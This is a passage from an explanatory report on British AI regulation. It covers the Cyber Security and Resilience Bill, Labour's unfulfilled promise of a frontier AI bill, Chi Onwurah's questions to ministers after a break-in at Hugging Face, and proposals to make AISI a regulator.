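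| Frontier AI bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Binding if passed | Promised in Labour's manifesto |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has the most legal force of the measures under way, but it is aimed at organisations that attackers might target. It could give a company that runs a data centre in Britain new duties to protect it, but would not require the company to show that a model is safe. The bill also leaves out government services such as the DWP's. After the attack, ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the bill should cover those services.

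Labour had promised in its election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after the election, the government had not introduced a bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed the delay on competing priorities. A year later, Downing Street's list of measures still did not include such a bill.

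Before Burnham's appearance, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the break-in at Hugging Face. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, whether the government was considering new legal requirements, and how confident ministers were that developers tested their models thoroughly enough before release. She requested a reply by 18 September. Burnham's four aims partly address her concerns, since they include quick reporting of incidents and independent checks, but he presented these as goals for an international agreement, not as duties in British law.

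Onwurah also worried about how close the government was to the companies. Matt Clifford, who had advised a prime minister on AI, had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She saw a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information. Her concern matters more when the government relies on companies' goodwill, because it has fewer ways to correct a decision that favours one of them.

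Critics outside Parliament wanted the government to use the power it does have over companies that sell in Britain. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that ministers should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. LabourList's article went further, proposing that Parliament outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and make AISI the regulator that enforces the ban.

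Companies might show AISI fewer unreleased models and internal figures if it became a regulator. A separate regulator could use AISI's findings and handle punishment itself, but companies would soon realise that anything they showed AISI might reach the regulator. Either arrangement would need the law that Labour promised.
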